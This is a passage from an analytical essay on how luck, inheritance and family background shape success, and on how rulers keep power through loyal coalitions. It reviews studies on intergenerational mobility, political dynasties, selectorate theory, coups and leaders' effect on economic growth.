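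This incumbency advantage may be slightly overstated. Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon (2011) found that the winners of very close House races tended to have had more money and experience beforehand, so the outcomes were not entirely random. In Indian state elections, however, Yogesh Uppal (2009) found that narrow winners were less likely than narrow losers to win the next time, perhaps because voters there blame incumbents for poor public services. Early luck therefore compounds only where holding a position makes it easier to keep.

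### A simulation that assumes much of its answer

The best-known claim that luck matters more than talent comes from a computer model. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated 1,000 people over 40-year careers. Talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and everyone started with 10 units of capital. Lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. An unlucky event always halved a person's capital. A lucky one doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent, so someone with a talent of 0.7 had a 70% chance of profiting from each lucky event.

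In a typical run, the richest person ended with 2,560 units of capital and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit. Like real wealth, the final capital was very unequal, with a fifth of the people owning 80% of it.

The economist David Henderson objected on Econlib (2018) that a model's match with the real distribution of wealth does not show that luck drives success in the real world, because luck was programmed into the model. One reader replied, fairly, that scientists often support a theory by showing that its predictions come true. But the match is weak evidence here because many other models would produce it too. For example, repeatedly doubling and halving people's wealth creates a few huge fortunes even if everyone is equally talented.

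The rules also limit the effect of talent, which cannot help people find opportunities, avoid disasters or recover from them. In the typical run, no one had more than ten lucky events. With ten, a person of average talent would be expected to double their capital six times and a person in the top 2% eight times, a fourfold difference in capital. For a person of average talent, having ten lucky events instead of none multiplies capital by about 64.

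Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent at the top because the richest person is usually only moderately talented. But, as in Lewis's example, that could happen even if talent helped a good deal, because there are so many moderately talented people. Over 10,000 runs of their model, someone with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to finish richest as someone with 0.6. On average, the richest person was 0.67 SDs above the mean in talent, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between talent and success. This is close to the real correlation between intelligence and leadership, but a model with different rules could have given almost any figure.

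*Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) finds a larger role for talent in a simulated dice game between players with different strategies. Winners were still usually luckier than losers. But players with better strategies could stay successful through long runs of bad luck, while those with the weakest strategy needed a lucky streak to win.

### Can luck have a share?

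When talent and luck multiply each other, nobody can say how much of a person's success comes from each, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Someone with great talent or a great opportunity achieves little without the other.

Researchers can estimate how much a particular piece of luck affected a particular group, for example how much a small donation affected new Kickstarter projects or a narrow win affected American politicians. They can also estimate how much of the variation in success is explained by measured traits, but the remainder includes experience, unmeasured skills and measurement error as well as luck.

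The answer also depends on when one starts counting luck. These experiments cover only the luck that comes after a song, a project or a career is under way. Nobody chooses their parents, so anyone who also counts birth into a rich or powerful family as luck will think luck matters much more.

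## How much wealth and office is inherited?

Economists usually measure the luck of birth by how closely children's incomes follow their parents'. They plot the logarithm of children's income against the logarithm of parents' income and call the slope of the fitted line intergenerational persistence. At a slope of 0.5, if one couple earns 10% more than another, their children will on average earn about 5% more. At a slope of 0, parents' income would not predict their children's, and at a slope of 1, children would on average keep the whole percentage advantage. The slope equals the correlation if incomes are equally spread out in both generations.

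Estimates of the slope depend a good deal on how researchers measure income. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (Torche and Corvalan, 2016) puts the American slope at about 0.2 when researchers know the parents' income for only one year, and at 0.4 to 0.6 when they average it over several years. A single year may include a large bonus or a spell without work, so it is a poor measure of the family's usual income.

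Even a slope of 0.4 seems to mean that family advantages fade quickly. Great-grandchildren would keep only about 6% of the original advantage (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). *What Do We Know So Far About Multigenerational Mobility?* (Solon, 2018) quotes the economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes, who concluded in 1986 that nearly all the advantages of ancestors disappear within three generations.

### Clark's hidden status

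The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks this calculation is badly wrong. In his model, each family has an underlying status that nobody observes directly. Income, education and occupation reflect it, but also a good deal of luck. Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, write the model as two equations:

child's hidden status = b × parent's hidden status + chance

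observed status = hidden status + noise

If hidden status has a variance of 1, the correlation between the observed status of parent and child is b ÷ (1 + variance of the noise), where b is the correlation between their hidden statuses. If b is 0.8 and the noise varies as much as hidden status does, the observed correlation is 0.4, which is typical for income. But noise does not build up from one generation to the next, so the correlation falls by only a fifth with each further generation.

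| Generations apart | Correlation if 0.4 simply repeats | Correlation in Clark's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, a man whose income is 2 SDs above average owes about half of that advantage to luck, which he does not pass on. His children keep 80% of the other half, so they are on average 0.8 SDs above the mean, and his grandchildren 0.64. The family's income seems to fall sharply in the first generation and much less in the second.

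Dutch marriage records fit this pattern. *Beyond the Parental Generation* found that the occupational status of brothers who married between 1854 and 1922 correlated at 0.50, and that of cousins at 0.32. It calculates that cousins would correlate at only 0.24 if only parents mattered. Cousins are two steps further apart on the family tree than brothers, so the correlation fell by about a fifth per step. But grandparents who help their grandchildren directly could produce the same result.

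Clark measures persistence (b) by averaging over everyone with the same rare surname, because good and bad luck should then cancel out. Clark and Cummins took rare surnames found among students at Oxford and Cambridge between 1800 and 1829 and compared their share of later students with their share of the population. The surnames were still over-represented between 1980 and 2009, and their slow decline gave a b of 0.73. Surnames that medieval families took from places gave 0.83 over seven centuries. State schools and student grants made no visible difference. In his book *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark proposed that b is about 0.75 in nearly every society.

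Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, used family trees covering 422,374 people with rarer surnames, born in England between 1600 and 2022. Among men born between 1780 and 1859, occupational status correlated at 0.58 for brothers, 0.43 for cousins, 0.27 for second cousins and 0.07 for fourth cousins, who share an ancestor five generations back. Across nine measures of status, the correlation fell to about 0.79 of its previous value with each further step apart in the family tree, compared with about 0.85 for wealth.

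Clark noticed that genes would produce the same steady decline. If people married without regard to status, genetic resemblance would halve with each step. If the genes that affect status correlate at m between husband and wife, each step leaves (1 + m) ÷ 2 of the resemblance. A figure of 0.79 therefore requires an m of about 0.57. That is a high correlation, though Clark cites some genetic studies of British couples that are consistent with it.

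### Objections to Clark

Family money would also produce a steady decline, because brothers share more of it than cousins do. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Clark's data in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* and found that men's occupational status correlated at 0.72 with their fathers' wealth in the earlier period. They argue that Clark's "heritability" measures everything that families pass on, including money, culture and contacts. Clark concedes that the data don't prove that genes cause status, but he thinks they suggest it, partly because sons whose fathers died young resembled them in status almost as much as other sons resembled theirs. This is a weak test, since a father who dies young can still leave his sons a house, wealth and helpful relatives.

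Genetic data suggest that genes explain a good part, but not all, of the resemblance between parents and children. The Norwegian study *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* found that genes could account for 62% of the correlation between parents' and children's education. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* estimates that genes account for up to 38% of the parent-child correlation in occupational status in Britain, not counting rare genetic variants.

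Benning and colleagues also found that correlations between parents and children in Clark's data generally fell over time, although Clark reports no increase in mobility. Both could be right if luck or measurement error grew, because children would then appear less like their parents while hidden status persisted as strongly as before. Whether that counts as more mobility depends on which of the two grew. More measurement error would change nothing for anyone, but more luck would mean that more poor children are getting rich, and I see no reason to dismiss that because their great-grandchildren may be poor again.

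Surname averages also include advantages that belong to a group, because, as Torche and Corvalan point out, people who share a surname may also share an ethnic group, a region or a reputation. Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, show why this raises the estimates. If children inherited a fifth of their parents' grit but four fifths of the advantage of living in a particular place, hardly any of an ancestor's grit would be left after three generations, while the advantage of place would take about twenty generations to fade as far. People with the same surname often share only a distant ancestor, so their average mostly reflects the traits that last. Clark's 0.75 may therefore be a better measure of how slowly old group differences disappear than of any one child's prospects.

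### Six centuries and two revolutions

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in a Florentine tax survey of 1427 with those of the city's taxpayers in 2011. The slope of 2011 earnings on 1427 earnings was 0.04. People whose surname put their ancestors at the 90th percentile in 1427 earned about 5% more than those whose ancestors were at the 10th, and had about 12% more real wealth. People were also more likely to work in certain elite occupations, such as law or banking, if their ancestors had.

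A 5% difference will not put anyone in power, but any difference after about 20 generations is remarkable. If 40% of an advantage survived each generation, about one part in 100 million would be left. A slope of 0.04 implies that about 85% survived each generation. The rate probably varied, since Barone and Mocetti found much less mobility in the fifteenth century than today. They matched people by surname rather than tracing actual descendants, and included only people who still live in Florence. Families that left or died out are therefore missing, although checks for this kind of bias did not change the results much.

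In China, the Communists confiscated the land of the old elite and later kept many of their children out of good schools. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) found that this worked for a generation, but the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have more schooling. Since the land was confiscated, the families must have passed on something else, such as skills, values, contacts or genes. Hungarian surnames show similar persistence. For one group of high-status surnames, *Social Mobility and Political Regimes*, which covers 1949 to 2017, estimates persistence at 0.80 among inventors and 0.71 among people in *Who's Who*.

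### Adopted children

Adoption separates the effects of genes from those of upbringing and money, provided that agencies don't match children to similar parents. In *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021) studied 2,254 Korean-born children whom Norwegian couples adopted as infants. Agencies assigned the children to approved couples effectively at random. Children who grew up with wealthier adoptive parents became wealthier adults. Without a genetic connection, the link between parents' and children's wealth was about half as strong as it was for birth children.

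Fagereng and colleagues attributed nearly 40% of the effect of adoptive parents' wealth on their children's wealth to gifts and bequests, which mattered most, and to the children's education, income and financial literacy. The unexplained part may come from habits or contacts that the data don't cover.

*Poor Little Rich Kids?* (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2015) uses wealth data on both the biological and the adoptive parents of Swedish adoptees. The home had a substantial effect on the adoptees' wealth, even before any inheritance, while factors before birth had a much smaller one. Biology mattered more for education, according to a summary by Microeconomic Insights. The Norwegian study gives a more reliable estimate of the size of the effect, because Swedish agencies may have placed children with adoptive parents who resembled their biological ones.

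Most families in these studies had ordinary savings, and large fortunes seem to pass more completely from parents to children. Barone and Mocetti cite research by Anders Björklund and colleagues, who found a slope of about 0.9 at the extreme top of the distribution in Sweden, which is otherwise known for high mobility.

### Self-made billionaires

Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025 and classed about two thirds as self-made, which leaves roughly 1,000 who inherited their fortunes. The bank UBS reported that 91 people became billionaires by inheritance that year and 196 through business.

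"Self-made" here means that someone built their fortune instead of inheriting it, though they may not have started from nothing. Forbes scores each person on its list of the 400 richest Americans from 1 (inherited everything and does nothing to increase it) to 10 (grew up poor and overcame major obstacles). Anyone with a 6 or more counts as self-made, and a 7 describes a founder who had a head start from wealthy parents. Someone who inherited a small business and made it worth billions gets a 5 and does not count. The two-thirds figure is therefore good evidence that most billionaires did not simply inherit their wealth, but it shows little about how much their families helped.

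### Political dynasties

Political office is harder to pass on to one's children than money because, outside monarchies, a politician's child still has to win a nomination and an election. But family helps a great deal. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz calculated in the New York Times in 2015 that about one in 50 baby-boomer sons of American governors became governors themselves, roughly 6,000 times the rate for other men their age.

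Only one in 50 governors' sons became a governor. But if political power follows a bell curve, that rate implies a correlation of a little over 0.6 between fathers and sons, more than twice the correlation between intelligence and leadership. The rate is estimated from a handful of men, but even if the true rate were one in 200, the correlation would be nearly 0.5.

These sons might have succeeded because they inherited talent, ambition or money. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Jason Snyder tested this in *Political Dynasties* (2009), using records of the US Congress since 1789. They compared members who narrowly won their first attempt at re-election with members who narrowly lost it. The two groups' families were probably much alike in talent, wealth and interest in politics, but the narrow winners were more likely to have a relative enter Congress later. Time in office itself must therefore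 have helped the relatives, probably by making the surname better known and bringing contacts and donors.

Estimates based on very close House races may overstate the effect, since the outcomes of those races are not entirely random. Only about 7% of members since 1966 had a relative who served before them, down from 11% before the Civil War.

Dynasties are much stronger in the Philippines. Pablo Querubín (2016) found that candidates for Congress or governor who barely won their first election were four or five times as likely to have a relative in office later as those who barely lost and never served. Term limits did little to weaken dynasties, since relatives often ran for the seat. According to Daniel Smith's *Dynasties and Democracy* (2018), more than a quarter of Japan's legislators in recent years have come from political families, while in most democracies the share rarely exceeds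 a tenth.

### Heirs who run companies

Family members can also inherit control of a company. Francisco Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, studied 335 changes of chief executive at publicly traded American companies. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related to the old one, the founder or a large shareholder. These companies were less profitable afterwards than those that appointed someone unrelated. The decline was concentrated in companies whose heirs had not attended a selective college, which suggests that their families had passed over abler candidates.

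Comparing the performance of companies run by heirs and by outsiders can mislead, because families may choose an heir when they expect hard times, or when the business is doing so well that anyone could run it. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2007) avoids this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is a matter of chance. Danish companies passed to a family member in about 39% of cases if the first child was a boy and 29% if it was a girl. By comparing the two groups, the paper estimates that choosing a family member lowers the return on assets by at least four percentage points.

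This estimate applies to companies where being the first-born son decided whether an heir got the job. Some of those sons may have been less suited to it than heirs whom the family would have chosen anyway. The damage was greatest in large companies and in industries that were growing fast or employed highly skilled workers, where a chief executive's ability probably matters most.

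## Why do rulers depend on loyal supporters and armed force?

No higher authority protects a ruler's position the way the law protects the shares that keep an heir in charge of a family company. He therefore stays in power only as long as enough people with votes, money or guns support him, and he cannot force all of them to do so. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to win over his guards.

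The best-known account of how rulers keep their supporters loyal is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), an earlier article by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, contains its core mathematics.

### The price of loyalty

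The theory describes every government, from a junta to a democracy, with the same few quantities. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the ruler, or a chance to become a supporter the ruler needs. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be millions of party members and the winning coalition a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party bosses. Each year the ruler has revenue (R), which he can spend on private rewards that go only to supporters, or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean courts and national defence. He keeps the rest.

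The size of the winning coalition affects how a ruler spends money. In an example from the 2002 article, a ruler has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. With 10 supporters, he can instead give them $100 each, which they would much prefer. With 100 supporters, he can give them only $10 each, so they would rather have the public good. With 50 supporters, each would get $20, so the two options are equally attractive.

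How much the ruler must spend on his supporters depends on what a challenger can offer them. A challenger can promise all the revenue to the people who help him take power, or R/W each. But he cannot credibly promise them a lasting place in his government, because once in office he will replace some of them with people he likes or trusts more. The theory assumes that everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to be chosen, so a defector has a W/S chance of keeping a place. The ruler's present supporters have already been through this selection and can expect to stay.

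Suppose the ruler pays only private rewards, g to each supporter every year, and a challenger who won would later pay the same. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next year. Then a supporter compares

value of staying = g ÷ (1 − d)

value of defecting = R/W + (W/S) × d × g ÷ (1 − d)

The ruler is safe if staying is worth at least as much as defecting. The lowest payment that achieves this is

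g = (R/W) × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d × W/S)

For example, a ruler with revenue of $1 billion a year might need 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A challenger can offer each supporter $1 million. If d is 0.9, the ruler can keep them loyal by paying each about $101,000 a year, or 10% of the challenger's offer. That leaves the ruler almost $900 million a year. If the selectorate were only 2,000 people, a defector would have a 50% chance of a place among the challenger's supporters, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about $182,000 a year, or 18% of the challenger's offer.

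A ruler can pay patient supporters less, because they care more about the future rewards they might lose. If d were 0.5, the ruler in the first example would have to pay half of what the challenger offered. Supporters also have little reason to be loyal to a dying ruler. If they are sure he will not survive the year, they will soon face a new ruler who may not keep them anyway, so he has to match the full $1 million. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) therefore expect supporters to start looking for another patron when a ruler seems seriously ill.

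A leader who gave only private rewards could keep 82% of the revenue, even if they needed the support of half the selectorate. Elected leaders can't do this because they have to rely on public goods, which people still enjoy after they defect. If a leader provided only public goods, defectors would lose nothing by being left out later, and the leader would have to spend all the revenue to match a challenger's offer.

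The formula does not include the ruler's intelligence, so a dull ruler whose supporters are few and easy to replace is as safe as a brilliant one in the same position. But the formula applies to a ruler who already has a coalition, and building one may take a good deal of skill.

### Corruption and long reigns

The theory predicts more corruption where the winning coalition is small. A ruler with few supporters gains little from honest courts, and he can reward those supporters cheaply by letting them take bribes. Because he has fewer people to pay, he also has more money left to steal. He does best with a small coalition and a huge selectorate, which may be why many dictators give everyone the vote and then rig the elections. His supporters would prefer a small selectorate, since it makes each of them harder to replace.

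The theory's prediction about how long rulers last is less secure. In the model, no ruler ever loses power, because he can always match the challenger's best offer, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have to add the assumption that the money a ruler keeps helps him survive a crisis. They report that autocrats last about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, and that an autocrat who gets through the first few years often rules until old age. This fits the theory, since supporters become surer of their places over time. But we would expect a gap anyway, because democracies hold regular elections and many have term limits.

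### Do the data support the theory?

The 2003 book reported that countries with larger coalitions did better on many outcomes, including economic growth, literacy and life expectancy. But its measure of coalition size correlates at 0.8 with democracy, which could bring these benefits for other reasons. The researchers tried to separate the two by predicting each country's democracy score from W and S, then controlling only for the part of the score that W and S didn't explain.

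Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that this method gives the same estimate for the effect of coalition size as leaving democracy out, so everything the two share is attributed to coalition size. When they controlled for democracy itself, 28 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance and another 5 reversed direction. The book's claim that moving from the smallest to the largest coalition added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

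This shows that the book's evidence did not isolate the effect of coalition size, though coalition size may still matter. If needing many supporters is a large part of what makes a country democratic, controlling for democracy removes some of the effect the theory predicts. The measures were also too crude to settle the matter. Coalition size (W) could take only five values and selectorate size (S) only three, and W correlated at 0.99 with W/S. The tests could therefore hardly check the loyalty formula, in which selectorate size matters separately.

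*Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) reports that the theory's originators accepted that their tests were wrong but published new ones that they said supported it. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a better measure of coalition size from V-Dem, a project that collects experts' ratings of political institutions. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally did best, even when dictatorships and democracies were examined separately. This is better evidence than the book's, but a measure can predict policy well even if rulers don't buy loyalty in the way the theory describes. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, propose a measure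 that relies less on regime type and is based on the population shares of the ethnic groups that hold power.

The hardest cases for the theory are in East Asia. Gallagher and Hanson point out that, under the theory, Communist countries should resemble North Korea, but China and Vietnam have combined a narrow ruling group with fast growth and large falls in poverty. South Korea and Taiwan also grew fast under dictators. One reason for the mismatch may be that the theory groups schools and roads with a free press, although a ruler can provide schools and roads while banning a free press. Another may be that it leaves out what the supporters want. A small coalition of exporters may demand good ports, which also help many other people.

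*Can't coalesce, can't constrain* argues that a dictator is safer when he shares power with many people, because a large group finds it harder to agree to act against him. The paper therefore disputes the claim that a larger coalition makes a ruler weaker. Selectorate theory may well miss the difficulty of agreeing, because it treats supporters as individuals who each weigh up an offer.

### Why rulers may avoid able ministers

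A ruler has to decide how competent his ministers and generals should be. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that a competent minister is dangerous because he can better judge when to betray the ruler.

Suppose one plot in five is strong enough to succeed if a minister joins it, and he would gain as much from a successful plot as he would lose from a failed one. A minister who can't tell strong plots from weak ones will stay loyal, since joining would end badly four times out of five. An able minister will ignore the weak plots and join the first strong one. The ruler is therefore safer with the less able minister, although he will get worse advice and government. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls this a "toy model" that illustrates the problem but is no use for precise forecasts.

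Zakharov (2016) argues in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* that an able official has less to lose if the ruler falls, because the next ruler will probably want to employ him. A mediocre official has more reason to stay loyal because he depends on his current patron for his position.

A ruler's own ability may affect how capable a deputy he can safely appoint. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a model in which the deputy may seize power. An incompetent ruler cannot expect to win such a contest, so he does without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Most dictators choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent, and Gehlbach's example is Stalin's deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very capable ruler can safely appoint a very capable deputy, as Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. These examples illustrate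 the model rather than test it, but they suggest one way intelligence could help a ruler after all.

Some evidence suggests that real rulers make this trade-off. Daniel Mattingly collected data on the careers of more than 1,200 officers in China's army. He argues that when Chinese leaders fear threats at home, they promote officers they have worked with before, and when they fear foreign enemies, they promote officers with combat experience. In Africa, many rulers have filled their armies with members of their own ethnic group. *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021) presents 70 years of data suggesting that this helps them stay in office, though rulers who last longer also have more time to do it.

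Some rulers seem to get both loyalty and ability. In Argentina's last military dictatorship, commanders could keep capable but discontented officers loyal by giving them posts near their home regions, according to Hertie School's *Christian Gläßel explores trade-offs in officer command assignments*. In a master's thesis on Chinese officials, Liu found that those he calls "weak experts" did well on high-tech patents and also praised Xi Jinping's campaigns more than others did. But praise is poor evidence of loyalty, and a ruler who promotes people for seeming loyal will promote some who are pretending. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* describes East German officials who rose further if they had been conscripts, apparently because military service had taught them to fake enthusiasm.

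### How Stalin built a coalition

Stalin assembled a winning coalition from an office that looked dull. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, weeks before Lenin's first stroke. The job put him in charge of the party's staff, which assigned thousands of officials a year to posts across the country. Local party secretaries strongly influenced who became delegates to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which confirmed the general secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power, since the people Stalin helped appoint helped keep him in office.

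Stalin's main rival, Leon Trotsky, had led the Red Army to victory in the civil war and was a far better speaker. In notes he dictated in the winter of 1922 to 1923, Lenin called Trotsky perhaps the most capable man on the Central Committee and advised the party to remove Stalin as general secretary. But the leadership kept Stalin, partly because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev feared Trotsky more. When those two turned against Stalin at the congress of December 1925, they lost by 559 votes to 65. The party expelled Trotsky two years later.

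James Harris, who studied the records of Stalin's office, argued that the office was too overworked to choose most appointees with care, so Stalin's support can't be explained simply by his packing the party with his own men. In Harris's view, local secretaries backed Stalin mainly because he protected them from rivals in their own regions. This is still an exchange of security for support, as in selectorate theory, but Stalin had to understand what the secretaries wanted, which takes thought, even if it isn't the kind of brilliance people saw in Trotsky.

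Stalin's supporters were not safe once he no longer needed them. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 had been arrested and shot. Stalin could replace them from the party's roughly two million members. He also had three of the army's five marshals killed or left to die in prison, which removed possible plotters but also some of his most experienced commanders shortly before the German invasion.

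### How dictators fall

Rulers have good reason to fear the people around them. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) distinguishes between threats from the masses and threats from the elites with whom a dictator shares power. Roughly two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, or nearly half of all dictators in the period. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a count of 245 leaders removed in coups between 1950 and 2024, or about three a year.

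Personalist dictators also have good reason to hold on to power. According to *How Tyrants Fall*, two thirds of those who lose it end up in prison, in exile or dead.

Rulers fear coups more than the number of successful ones suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in their study of unrealized threats, argue that a ruler who sees signs of a coup will purge his coalition before it happens, while one who fears a popular uprising will widen his coalition. The coups that do happen are often those that nobody saw coming. In their data, the estimated risk of a coup or revolt predicted changes in political institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolts did.

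An army that can crush a rebellion can also overthrow the ruler, so armed force makes a ruler both stronger and more vulnerable, at least while those who carry the weapons can change sides. A ruling party may reduce this danger. Beatriz Magaloni argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that party dictatorships outlast military ones because a party that controls promotion can credibly promise ambitious officials that they will rise if they wait. Those officials then have less to gain from a coup.

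### Killing kings

European kings once faced similar risks. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22% died violently, including 15% who were murdered, according to the University of Cambridge. That is about one murder for every 100 years of rule, roughly a thousand times the rate among the general population in western Europe today. The most common motive was to take the throne. The danger fell considerably over the period.

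Even a monarch's natural death could start a war. Many of Europe's civil and international wars broke out when rivals fought to succeed a monarch who had died, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022).

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* that nobles have little reason to stay loyal to an ageing king who has no heir, since he cannot reward them after his death. But naming a powerful adult heir, such as the king's brother, is also risky, because he may not want to wait for the king to die. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, avoids both problems. The nobles know whom to support, and the heir is usually a generation younger than the king, so he can wait for the throne and is often too young to gather followers of his own.

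Kokkonen and Sundell compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that those in states with primogeniture were less likely to lose their thrones to rivals. Later research on 27 monarchies, which Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises, also found that primogeniture was associated with longer reigns and fewer civil wars at successions. Some of these differences may be because strong dynasties found it easier to establish primogeniture.

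Primogeniture selects an heir regardless of ability and could put a small child on the throne, whereas electing a king or passing the crown to a brother tended to produce an adult who could lead an army. States such as France, England and Sweden still switched to primogeniture, and over time it largely displaced the alternatives. These states seem to have valued a predictable heir more than the chance to choose a better one.

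## Does a ruler's ability change what happens to the state?

If a ruler's ability makes little difference to the state, monarchies lost almost nothing by adopting primogeniture, which made the heir predictable. Thomas Carlyle wrote in 1841 that history was the biography of great men, while Leo Tolstoy thought leaders were history's slaves.

A ruler's record can't settle whether ability matters, because good times help rulers stay in power and look able. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, cite evidence that American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and that coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast. Historians may also call a king shrewd because his reign went well, and estimates of American presidents' IQs have the same problem. To find out what rulers contribute, researchers need differences between rulers that the state's fortunes did not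 cause.

### When leaders die in office

Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since a heart attack is as likely in a boom as in a recession. They excluded assassinations, which hard times may provoke. Their data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and 57 of the leaders' deaths met these criteria. For each death, they compared economic growth per person in the five years before it with the five years after.

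On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died, as one would expect if good leaders are as likely to die as bad ones. But the changes in either direction were unusually large. Growth in these countries had an SD of about 6 percentage points from year to year, so the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6² ÷ 5 = 14.4 even if leaders had no effect. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher, an extra 4.5. If the dead leader and the successor each contribute half of that, the SD of leaders' effects is the square root of about 2.2, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years, a country whose leader was one SD better than average would be 16% richer than it would have been under an average leader.

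The effect came mainly from autocrats, for whom a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. It was especially strong where no political parties or legislature restrained them. Jones and Olken detected no effect on growth when democratic leaders died. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

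These results show that who rules matters, but they don't show that intelligence is the reason. Jones and Olken infer a leader's quality from growth itself. Mao forced farmers into collectives and Machel nationalised all private land, and a more intelligent leader with the same beliefs might have done just as much harm.

Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011), in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, extended the method to leaders between 1875 and 2004 and came a little closer to measuring ability by looking at their education. Growth fell by 0.71 points on average after the death of a leader with a postgraduate degree, compared with 0.05 points after the death of one without, according to a passage quoted in Roving Bandit's *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011).

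A degree is some evidence of ability, but it also reflects family background and what the person learned. In *Leaders' Education and Economic Liberalization*, Li, Xi and Yao (2018) treat education mainly as a source of ideas. Using data on more than 140 countries, they found that educated leaders liberalised their economies more, especially if they had studied economics or natural science. If liberalisation raised growth, educated leaders could have done better because of their beliefs, even if they were no more intelligent than others.

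### Inbreeding as a natural experiment

The ideal test would put people of different ability on the throne at random. Ottinger and Voigtländer argue in *History's Masters* that Europe's hereditary monarchies came fairly close to this. They studied 339 reigns in 13 states between the 10th and 18th centuries.

The measure of ability comes from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who graded Europe's royals in the early 20th century. Woods read histories and reference works and graded each ruler's intellect as plus, minus or in between, trying to leave moral character aside. He rated 123 of these rulers as clearly capable and 128 as clearly incapable. He also graded how each state fared during the reign, considering its finances, army, trade, and law and order.

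The two sets of grades correlate at about 0.62, far higher than the usual correlation between intelligence and leadership. But Woods gave both grades, and he may have rated kings more highly if their countries flourished. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore also measured changes in the state's territory and urban population during each reign, which don't depend on his opinion.

To deal with bias in the ability ratings, they used inbreeding among royal families, who had married their relatives for centuries. Inbreeding tends to lower intelligence, because a child of related parents is more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings,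 if the parents are not related in any other way.

Carlos II of Spain, who became king in 1665 at the age of four, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.4%. Half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece. The rest came from earlier marriages between relatives, since all his grandparents descended from one couple, Joanna and Philip I of Castile. Carlos did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. Woods called him an "imbecile" and described a reign of poverty, hunger and disorder. Carlos III, who inherited the same throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%. Woods judged that he was "not brilliant, but had a very well-balanced mind", and Spain's finances and trade improved under him.

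Neither man became king because of his ability. Their parents did not know that marrying a relative might produce a less able heir, because scientists did not accept this about humans until the 20th century. Woods believed that marriages between successful dynasties produced better rulers, so any bias he had about inbreeding should have hidden its effect.

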